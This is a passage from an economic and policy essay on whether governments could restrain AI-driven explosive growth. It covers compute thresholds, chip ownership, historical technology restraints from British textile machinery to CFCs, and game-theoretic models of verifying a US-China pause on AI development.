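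The EU's training-compute threshold is already a somewhat less reliable guide to a model's capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about twice the 10^25 at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24, well below the threshold. Yet it scores 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 126 for the first version of GPT-4.

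Governments could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but they would then have to monitor many more places. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. That is enough for roughly 280 clusters of 72,000 chips, or 280,000 clusters of 72. Inspectors could visit all the larger clusters, but each of the smaller ones would fit in an ordinary office building.

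A fixed threshold would still slow progress. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If methods also improve threefold a year, the effective compute of the best run grows 15-fold a year, or nearly four doublings. A strict cap on run size would leave only the threefold gain, about one and a half doublings, so capability would advance at roughly 40% of its former pace. If methods improve tenfold a year, the figure would be about 60%. The cap would slow AI further if algorithmic progress depends on larger runs.

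### The surveillance argument

Erdil and Besiroglu foresee surveillance that goes beyond inspecting smaller clusters. If training an AI needed no more energy and data than a human brain uses to learn, enforcement would be like tracking every human born. They expect the first AI that can replace workers to need far more of both.

Their figure of 10^15 operations a second allows a rough estimate of the compute a brain uses to learn. Over thirty years, a brain working at that rate performs about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Those 72 H100 chips could perform as many in 100 days. On this estimate, training compute would have to fall only a thousandfold from 10^27 operations to match a human education.

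The brain is proof that such efficient learning is possible, but it is little help in predicting when engineers will achieve it. A baby starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much of human ability depends on that inheritance. Developers might reach the same efficiency in five years or fifty. A restraint that lasted fifty years would meet even Erdil and Besiroglu's requirement of several decades.

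AI could also speed up the search for better methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that much algorithmic progress comes from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate fairly early. Barnett concludes that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as training. That would require surveillance of ideas as well as machines, though he notes that few people can currently advance the frontier.

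#### Published models and scattered training

Once a model has been published, people can use it without training their own. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that a cluster of a few chips can run it. The largest open-weight models are about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, and once thousands of people have downloaded one, no government can recall it. A limit on training therefore has to take effect before anyone publishes a model with the capability it is meant to prevent.

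Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Frontier companies and smaller groups publish research on how to do this efficiently, mostly for ordinary commercial reasons. If the methods improve enough, a government that looks only for very large data centres could miss a very large run. But spreading the chips out doesn't reduce the number needed, so governments could still limit such runs if they tracked chips from the factory onwards. Otherwise they would have to inspect smaller sites, which again means more surveillance.

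### The frontier gets more expensive

The cost of any fixed capability falls over time, but the cost of training the best models keeps rising. Epoch AI finds that frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, if a frontier run costs $100 million, one three years later would cost $4.3 billion, which very few organisations could pay. After ten years the cost would be about $28 trillion, so the trend must slow. The first AI able to replace most workers will probably still come from a very expensive frontier run.

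Timing therefore matters more than the average fall in costs suggests. Before anyone has trained such a model, governments that want to prevent it need to control only the few organisations at the frontier. Once one of them has trained it, other organisations know it can be done and may be able to learn from the model's answers. The number able to build one then starts to grow.

The lag of open-weight models gives some idea of how long this takes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first public closed model to match its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

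| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities | 3 months | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General capabilities, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the British figure from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with published questions but 8 to 10 months on private ones, where developers can't prepare for the questions.

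On any of these measures, if a restraint bound only the leading closed developers, others would publish an equivalent model in less than a year. The followers would then have to pay for the next advance themselves, with no stronger model to copy, and their past speed at catching up doesn't show that they could make that advance.

Published models also spread quickly to cheap equipment. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that continued, people could run an AI capable of replacing workers at home within about a year of its first appearance, but each machine would do only a small amount of work.

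### Running an economy takes far more equipment

In the textbook growth equation, explosive growth of 30% a year without better technology takes about 30% more workers and 30% more machines each year. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so the first year alone would require roughly a billion AI workers, if each did as much as an average person. At Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 each, the computing equipment and electricity for them would cost $15 trillion, about half of America's yearly output, and it would be hard to spend that much in secret.

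On the same assumptions, one H100 can run about 1.6 AI workers, so a billion workers would require about 625 million H100s. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 32 million workers, even if software were as efficient as the brain. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 limit of 100 million simulated workers was higher because it counted every kind of computer.

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. A billion AI workers would need more than 400 data centres of that size. Each data centre would draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI. All the world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a government looking for such sites would have plenty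 of time to notice one.

#### Who owns the chips

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also calculates that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Governments that wanted to limit how much work AI does could start with these five American companies.

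Concentration helps much less with training. The remaining 29% amounts to nearly 6 million H100s, enough for at least 58 runs of 100,000 chips each, or 580 runs of 10,000. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the leading developers, together had access to fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. Dozens of other companies could therefore train a powerful model even if five companies own most of the chips. Barnett adds that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, although most chips are still in American data centres.

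#### Running AI also gets cheaper

The best reply to the argument from visibility is that the $15 trillion figure will not stay fixed. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. They attribute about a threefold annual drop to better algorithms, and most of the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

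If AI software reached the brain's efficiency and then kept improving threefold a year, the 20 million H100s sold by the end of 2025 could run a billion AI workers after a little more than three years, with no new data centres. To keep the AI workforce constant, governments would have to remove two-thirds of the chips from use every year. A cap on chips would lose its effect about as fast as a compute threshold does at the low end of the estimates.

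Making AI cheaper to train increases the number of people the government must watch, whereas making it cheaper to run mostly lets existing chip owners do more. The government would still know where the large data centres were, and could tax their work, limit their electricity or forbid them to serve certain customers. Cheaper running would add people to watch only if AI workers ran well on home computers.

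Even then, the work itself would be visible, because people buy what it produces. A ten-person firm that prepares accounts for ten thousand companies is easy to notice, as are the factories, mines and power stations that a rapidly growing economy needs. Regulators would miss some software and advice, especially when it is sold across borders, but they would not miss houses, cars or hospital treatment.

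### Which restraints survive cheap training

| Restraint | Effect of cheaper training | Who must be watched |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | A given capability slips below it within a few years | Few at first, then too many |
| Threshold lowered every year | Works for as long as inspectors can find smaller clusters | Many more each year |
| Ban on publishing model weights | Works until someone outside the ban trains and publishes an equivalent | Every developer with a comparable model |
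| Cap on chips or data centres | Remains enforceable, but each chip does more work | Chipmakers and large owners |
| Ban on AI in certain occupations | Little direct effect | Businesses that sell the service |
| Limits on robots and factories | Little direct effect | Manufacturers and landowners |

Cheap training therefore defeats rules that try to stop anyone from obtaining a capability. Rules on large-scale use remain enforceable within a country, though cheaper AI makes them more expensive to keep. A government can punish a hospital that replaces its doctors with AI, no matter who trained the model, because the hospital has an address, a licence and patients.

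Premise 5 is thus a much bigger problem for people who restrain AI for safety than for people who want to hold down growth. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, one hidden copy might be enough for a disaster, but even a thousand hidden copies doing accounts would add nothing noticeable to world output. Erdil and Besiroglu are right that lasting limits on training would require extraordinary surveillance, but a government could leave training alone and still prevent explosive growth at home by limiting what businesses do with AI. Preventing it worldwide would require other governments to do the same. Cheap training makes that less likely, because a country that once lacked the money or expertise to build its own AI could now do so, stay out of any agreement, and use the AI freely.

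## Technologies that were restrained and technologies that were not

Governments have tried to restrain valuable technologies before, sometimes alone and sometimes with nearly every other government. Some of these restraints were evaded from the start, while others have lasted half a century. How long a restraint on AI could last depends partly on which of these technologies AI resembles.

### Britain's machines

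British inventors mechanised cotton spinning in the 1760s, and Parliament then tried for decades to keep the new machines at home. Laws passed mainly in the 1770s and 1780s banned the export of textile machinery, while others, going back to 1718, barred skilled workers from taking their trades abroad. Jeremy (1977) traced these efforts through Board of Trade records in *Damming the Flood* and found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and that even very ingenious officials could not enforce it.

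In 1824 a parliamentary committee reported that many able artisans had gone abroad despite the ban on their emigration, and that stopping a determined one was "extremely difficult, if not impossible", according to Hansard, the official record of debates. Parliament lifted the ban that year. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* describes one emigrant, William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter who later built spinning machines in what is now Belgium.

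The ban on exporting machines lasted until 1843, with growing exceptions. Manufacturers could export steam engines freely and some textile machines under licence, but not the machines that did the final spinning, so smugglers took those out. Hansard's *Exportation of machinery* records the smugglers' rates, which the MP Mark Philips read out in 1841. Smugglers charged a premium of 40 to 50% for bulky machines, 10 to 25% for small ones and 25% for everything a cotton mill needed. One exporter boasted of having shipped 500 banned cloth-cutting blades as "chaff cutters".

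These premiums did little to protect British cloth. William Gladstone, who introduced the repeal in 1843, quoted an estimate by opponents of machinery exports that machines accounted for at most 5% of the value of the goods made with them (Hansard). A 25% premium on the machines would therefore have raised the cost of foreign cloth by at most 1.25%.

The ban also gave other countries a reason to make their own machines. Belgian machinery exports more than tripled between 1834 and 1838, from £69,000 to £236,000, though Gladstone admitted that 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. Juhász (2015) found that during the Napoleonic Wars, mechanised spinning had expanded most in the parts of the French Empire best shielded from British trade. American chip controls seem to be helping Chinese chipmakers in much the same way.

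Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. That is probably a little too strong. Nobody knows how fast the machines would have spread without the bans, and Gladstone said that foreign mills had once paid 50% more for machinery than British mills did.

The case is also flawed as a precedent because Britain never restrained itself. It used its machines as fast as it could build them and tried only to deny them to others. The bans are therefore a good guide to chip export controls but a poor one to an agreement in which the leading countries also restrain themselves.

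### Nuclear weapons

Four countries had nuclear weapons in March 1963. President Kennedy told reporters that month that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or even 25 nuclear-armed countries (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). Nine countries have nuclear weapons now, with about 12,187 warheads in total (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, usually gets much of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, five countries may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections of their nuclear plants. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left.

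Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Fourteen of the 31 countries never launched a programme, but more than half of those that did acquired weapons, so restraint worked best before a country launched a programme.

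An AI regime as successful as nuclear non-proliferation would not prevent explosive growth. The nine nuclear-armed countries produce about 55% of world output. If AI raised their growth to 30% a year while everyone else stayed at 3%, world growth would start at 18% and pass 20% within two years. Limiting the number of owners makes sense for nuclear weapons, because each new owner is one more country that could start a nuclear war. But limiting ownership of AI would prevent explosive growth only if it excluded the largest economies, and the United States and China would almost certainly be among the owners.

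Most countries also gave up less by forgoing nuclear weapons than they might by restricting AI. Nuclear weapons earn no income, and several countries that could have built them, such as Germany and Japan, rely on American protection instead. Even so, cooperation is weakening. Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in 2025. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the treaty's members ended their latest review in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022.

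### Nuclear power

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but their share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Jeffrey Heninger gives these figures in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay for AI Impacts, and notes that between 1978 and 2013 nobody in the United States began building a reactor that went on to produce power.

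Nuclear plants had become prohibitively expensive to build in the United States. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* puts "overnight" construction costs, which exclude interest, at roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s and nearly $11,000 for plants completed after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Building a reactor took 40 to 60 months in the 1960s and often 150 to 200 by the late 1970s. Because the overnight figures exclude interest, they understate the cost of these delays.

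Analysts still disagree about how much of this increase came from regulation. *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, from the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power, argues that rules were the main cause and criticises progressives who blame a lack of standard designs. The two explanations are hard to separate, because when a rule changes during construction, engineers have to redesign the plant, and then no two plants are alike.

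Other countries regulated reactors without such an increase. France repeated one design through the late 1970s and early 1980s, and usually finished each reactor in 65 to 90 months, with only modest cost rises. South Korea's costs fell from $3,527 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997, according to the edition of Pielke's article published by the think tank AEI. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that stronger regulation, together with domestic supply chains, could make nuclear power cheaper. The elevenfold rise in American costs is therefore better read as an upper limit on regulation's effect than as an estimate of it.

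The data are also contested. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiled costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that cost trends differed by country and period. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler object to this analysis in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*.

A government can stop a technology at home without banning it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept licensing reactors, but few companies could make money by building one. A rule requiring slow human checks of all AI work could have a similar effect.

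### Ozone and edited embryos

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful global restraint on a commercial product. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and soon agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in the rest. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

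Two features of the Montreal Protocol would also help an AI agreement. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay out, and richer members pay poorer ones to switch. But CFCs had substitutes that let people keep their refrigerators, and large producers such as DuPont expected to make money by selling them. The nearest substitute for an AI worker is a human worker, which the economy already has, so a country that used human workers instead would give up the extra growth.

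Violations of the CFC ban can also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. Air sampling can't detect an AI training run, though satellite images can show a large data centre.

Restraint on editing the genes of human embryos has held without a comparable treaty. Many countries ban the practice. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, scientists almost everywhere condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

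Heritable embryo editing is in one respect the closest match to cheap AI, because the equipment is affordable and many laboratories could probably do what He Jiankui did. But a scientist who breaks the rule usually wants credit from colleagues who disapprove of doing so, whereas a company that uses AI to prepare accounts gets paid whether or not anyone admires it. Parents also give up little under the restriction so far, since embryo screening already lets most couples avoid passing on a serious inherited disease.

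### Arms control or nuclear energy?

| Technology | Value forgone | Military use | Capable actors | Ease of detection | Substitutes | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British textile machines | Large for foreign buyers, none for British mills | Indirect | Any country with a few skilled emigrants | Hard | Foreign-made machines | About 70 years, leaking throughout |
| Nuclear weapons | Security, but no income | Very large | 31 countries explored a programme | Fairly easy for fuel plants, harder for warheads | Protection by an ally | Since 1970, for most countries |
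| Nuclear power | Possibly cheaper electricity | Shares technology with weapons | About 30 countries run reactors | Very easy | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | 35 years in the US, never worldwide |
| CFCs | Small | Little | Chemical companies in many countries | Easy | Yes, within a few years | Since 1989 |
| Edited embryos | Small so far | None | Many laboratories | Hard | Embryo screening | Since the 2010s, with one known breach |
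| AI that replaces workers | Perhaps a tenfold rise in growth | Large | A few companies, then many | Easy for large-scale use, hard for small training runs | Human workers | No restraint yet |

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control than the regulation of nuclear energy, because countries have more to gain from AI than from reactors. A country without reactors can burn gas, but they argue that AI has far more potential economic value than nuclear energy and could also bring an overwhelming military advantage. They therefore expect countries to coordinate imperfectly, as with nuclear weapons, and the technology to spread anyway.

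The nuclear comparison holds for military uses of AI but is weaker for economic uses, which are more central to the argument. Countries that renounced nuclear weapons lost no growth as a result. By the table's criteria, AI would be harder to restrain than either nuclear weapons or nuclear power, because it combines the military incentive of the first with a stronger economic incentive than the second. The one clear advantage for regulators is that large-scale use of AI is easy to see, since a country would struggle to hide an economy that doubles every three years, whereas it can hide a few warheads for decades.

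Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that few, if any, past technologies were able to raise output tenfold. The closest they find are the farming methods of the Neolithic and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, such as the steam engine and the cotton gin. They see no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay either transformation.

Evidence is lacking partly because there have been few attempts at restraint. No group of countries ever agreed to do without steam power. Individual rulers, such as Francis I of Austria, did resist it, and their countries fell behind while industry grew elsewhere. That supports the claim that restraint must hold nearly everywhere, but it isn't evidence of what would have happened if restraint had held.

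### Restraint without a treaty

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that countries compete, so each is tempted to allow what the others forbid. In *The World Forager Elite*, a 2020 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that regulators behave differently. He asks how American attitudes could have held back nuclear power and aviation when dozens of other countries were free to choose differently. His answer is that influential people around the world talk to one another and reach a consensus, which officials everywhere then follow. A regulator who departs from the consensus takes far more blame if something goes wrong than one who made the same mistake as everybody else.

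His first example is radio, where most countries copied the American system for allocating frequencies, which he thinks was a bad one. China didn't allow human cloning when other countries banned it, though many people had expected it to. In early 2020 health authorities planned to treat the new coronavirus like earlier ones, until opinion changed and most of the world adopted lockdowns and masks within weeks. He adds that only a few countries can use a new technology at first, so they write the first rules, and cautious regulators elsewhere later hesitate to go against those rules.

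The theory challenges the strongest part of the reply, because if regulators copy one another, restraint could become nearly global without a treaty, inspectors or penalties for holdouts. In *Growth and regulation* (2020), the economist John Cochrane raises the same possibility for climate policy. He wonders whether one state's costly rules might be worthwhile after all if the idea behind them can spread widely among the world's elites.

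Heninger argues that new technology is usually invented in one or a few cities with the right mix of skills, money and culture. If regulation destroys such a cluster, it typically doesn't reappear in another country. American nuclear rules applied only in the United States, yet countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for example, produces 2 megawatts of heat and follows an American one that produced 7 megawatts in the late 1960s.

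He also questions whether AI's enormous value would tempt governments as much as economists suppose. Policymakers have only other people's word that AI will bring explosive growth, and promoters of nuclear power made grand promises too.

#### The countries that kept building reactors

Neither argument explains the construction record well. Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* points out that the United States stopped building reactors after Three Mile Island but the rest of the world did not. France, Japan and South Korea built most of their reactors after American companies had stopped ordering them. China accounts for half of recent new reactors and could overtake the United States as the largest producer of nuclear power by 2035, according to McKinsey's *Nuclear power a renaissance in the making*. Hanson concedes that nuclear power may be a special case, because it is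 close to weapons technology and few countries can afford to develop it alone.

Heninger's claim about designs fits the evidence better. Other countries built many reactors but few with fundamentally new designs, although American rules may not be the reason. Testing a new design costs billions, and electricity companies had little reason to take the risk when the old designs worked.

Heninger concludes that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation. On his account, American rules could slow the arrival of AI able to replace most workers, because the leading developers are concentrated in the United States. Once such AI existed, other countries could adopt it as France adopted the American pressurised-water reactor, and growth depends on adoption. His argument therefore supports a long delay before such AI exists much better than it supports restraint afterwards.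 The doubt he attributes to policymakers would disappear at about the time it arrived, since they could see a neighbour's output doubling.

#### AI policy in 2025 and 2026

AI policy since 2025 also appears to contradict Hanson. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025, less than two weeks before the European Union's first bans on certain uses of AI took effect. American federal policy has since relied on voluntary commitments, while the EU has kept a binding law.

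Governments have still often copied one another's AI policies. New York and Illinois followed California's template for regulating frontier AI developers, though the White House has proposed to override such laws. The EU then moved closer to American policy by postponing its rules for high-risk uses. In national parliaments, speakers propose supporting AI far more often than restricting it. Shared opinion may well be shaping AI policy around the world, but so far it mostly favours AI. Hanson's theory predicts that countries will adopt similar policies, and those policies could be permissive.

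He also expects policy to vary more over time than between countries, so current attitudes are weak evidence about policy in the 2030s. Industry opinion has already changed quickly once, when the largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. Governments might do the same just as quickly after a bad enough accident.

But a consensus that forms in weeks can also collapse, and a restraint on growth would have to last for decades. The pandemic measures Hanson cites were gone from most countries within three years. Regulators conform because they fear blame for a failure that others avoided. If a few countries began to grow at 30% a year without a disaster, regulators elsewhere would face blame for conforming. Shared opinion could therefore produce a nearly global restraint more easily than the usual reply assumes, but it would do little to maintain that restraint once a country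 defected and prospered.

### What a handful of cases can show

The people who use these cases chose them to make a point. Heninger looked for technologies that societies had resisted, including geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and he says that most technologies never face a ban. Hanson lists rules that spread across the world but leaves out genetically modified crops, which farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina have planted on a vast scale while European farmers grow almost none. Europe still imports modified soya for animal feed, a fair example of leakage. Other cases may be missing because the technology was restrained so early that nobody remembers it.

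A more serious problem is that governments have kept up restraints mostly where they gave up little, as with CFCs and edited embryos, or where the technology earned nothing, as with nuclear weapons. None of these cases involved a serious joint attempt to forgo a huge economic gain, so we can't tell from them whether such an attempt would fail or whether nobody has had a reason to make one.

Britain's bans are the only attempt in the table to hold back a technology on that scale, and a single failure is weak evidence. Someone who starts by treating every success rate for such attempts, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely would give the next attempt a 50% chance of success, and would lower that to 33% after one failure. Even that calculation gives the precedent too much weight, because Britain acted alone and restrained only its customers.

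Heninger reports that most of the global pauses he found have lasted about 50 years, which would satisfy Erdil and Besiroglu's requirement of several decades. But many of these pauses began around 1970 and are still in force, so their full length is not yet known. They do show that a restraint can last for decades without a world police state.

Incentives remain a better guide to AI than historical precedent, and they support Erdil and Besiroglu's doubts about restraint once AI that can replace workers exists and some country has shown what it is worth. Before then, history offers more support for restraint than their example of nuclear arms control suggests, because governments and investors have often given up technologies whose value nobody had yet demonstrated.

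## Whether an agreement between rivals can last

Most of the restraints that have lasted for decades required the countries that accepted them to give up little. An agreement to restrain AI would require its members to give up economic growth and perhaps military power, and each would suspect the others of continuing the restricted work in secret. Its survival would depend above all on whether the United States and China could monitor each other well enough, and for long enough, to deter cheating.

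### What an agreement would contain

Barnett describes an agreement built around a ban on large training runs. He takes its main terms from a proposal that Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025:

- Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of compute.
- Owners must move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into a monitored data centre.
- Monitoring equipment there checks that nobody uses the chips for forbidden training or tampers with them.
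- Governments track chip production, so that new chips go only to monitored centres.
- Governments restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on general capabilities or on training across scattered sites.
- Each country enforces these rules at home and lets the others verify that it does.

The terms depend on one another. Inspectors can enforce the compute limit only if they know where the chips are, and they will soon lose count unless they also track new chip production. The research limits are meant to stop small, unmonitored clusters from becoming powerful enough to matter.

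Barnett wants governments to act before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, so companies could keep running existing ones. Countries would therefore give up less by joining the agreement. But if existing models could already replace most workers, preventing explosive growth would also require limits on their business use, and foreign inspectors would have to verify compliance.

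Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. But a government that only wanted to slow AI, or to make developers use certain safety methods, would need nearly the same ability to monitor how its rivals used their chips as it would need for a halt. Governments that wanted only safety reports and legal liability would not need most of that monitoring.

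### Proving that nothing is hidden

Rivals need to check the chips a country has declared and, harder still, confirm that it has no large undeclared stock. Smuggled chips leave few records, and a government that expects a treaty has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand. Undeclared chips may also be in military data centres, which no government wants foreigners to enter. Even a country that has declared all its chips may be unable to prove it, and its rivals' suspicion alone could end the agreement.

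Research is harder still to verify. Inspectors could regularly interview researchers about their work, but some researchers might move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A state may also be as unwilling to open a secret laboratory as a military data centre, even if the laboratory does nothing forbidden. Few people can currently advance the frontier, which helps inspectors because a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. Inspectors would lose that advantage once AI could do the research.

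If countries stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, they could switch their chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that they are off. Barnett treats this as a last resort because nobody could then use the chips for anything. Of all the versions of his agreement, this one would slow growth the most and give both sides the strongest reason to leave.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns enough about a data centre to verify compliance may also learn how to attack it. A government might therefore refuse inspection even if it intended to keep the agreement.

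Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties show that rivals can sometimes agree to inspections, but AI may be a harder case because an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, while a thief can carry a whole model out of a data centre on a hard drive. Monitoring satellite pictures, electricity supplies and sales records could replace some visits, but would provide less certainty.

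### What governments could lose for good

Barnett worries most that governments will lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide they want to. He lists 15 ways this could happen, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Successful evasion of chip monitoring |
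| Usefulness of the compute limit | Better training methods; new kinds of AI, including models that improve by running longer | Training spread across many sites; failed limits on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people | None | None |
| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspection; weak enforcement |

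Every item in the "almost impossible" column is knowledge or software. Researchers can't unlearn a better training method. A company can delete a dangerous model, but it can't prove to a foreign government that no copy remains, because ordinary training already puts many copies on many chips. Barnett therefore thinks preventing such a model from being trained is far easier than controlling it afterwards.

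The political obstacles look more manageable, since a government that refuses inspections this year might accept them after a bad enough accident. The most important exception for growth is dependence on AI, because it becomes harder for a government to stop as businesses rely more on AI and investors stake more money on its progress. Explosive growth would quickly make this worse. An agreement to hold growth down would therefore be easiest to sign before growth accelerates, although few politicians would see a reason for it then.

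Geopolitical change could also make an agreement impossible. If AI development spread to more countries, more of them would have to sign, and some might no longer follow either the United States or China. A war between those two would end ordinary diplomacy and rule out mutual inspection.

Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. That argument could justify almost any precaution, but it is more persuasive here because his first steps, such as tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them and sharing information with rivals, are fairly cheap and don't stop anyone from training a model.

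### How a pause uses up the time to respond

Detecting cheating is useful only if there is still time to respond. Gan, whose earlier model dealt with a single company and its regulator, asks how much time two rival countries would have and how that time would change during a pause.

His example has a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop developing more capable models for 36 months, while they continue safety research and keep adding chips. Each must worry that the other will secretly resume development.

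#### Diffusion and catch-up time

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. In his example, diffusion closes about 11% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, and must cover the last stretch mostly by itself. With a constant speed of research a, a diffusion rate δ and an initial gap G, it catches up after this many months:

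T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

If a follower is six months behind and gets four-fifths of its progress from the leader, the leader could pause alone for about a year before the follower catches up.

A unilateral slowdown can be worse than a unilateral pause. In Gan's new model, a ceiling on monthly risk, which Gan's earlier paper favoured, raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97% when a foreign rival is racing. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, when models are most dangerous, and gives a less careful follower time to catch up.

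#### The response window

During a joint pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but in Gan's example each country's computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more chips to use. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.74 months if it cheated after two.

The leader must respond within that time, which Gan calls the response window. He subtracts from it the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, which he sets at zero in the main example. A system that detected cheating after ten months would be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later, even though neither country would appear to have gained on the other.

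#### The price of deterrence

Gan gives each outcome a value on an arbitrary scale. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If it cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time, it gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the rival restarts, the race resumes and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches

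(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

The bar for inspectors is surprisingly low at the start of the pause. Inspectors who would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme are good enough, because they have a 32% chance of finding it within the first 12 months. As the window shrinks, they must work faster to keep the same chance, and that costs more.

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 minus 1.0), so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The agreement is possible if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than that.

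| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost of inspections starts to exceed the gain from the agreement at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

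Deterrence in this sense gives little protection, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring at the start, inspectors would have only a 49% chance of catching a cheat in time. Racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so two governments that each expected the other to race might never sign.

### How far to trust the dates

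The date depends heavily on the details of the example.

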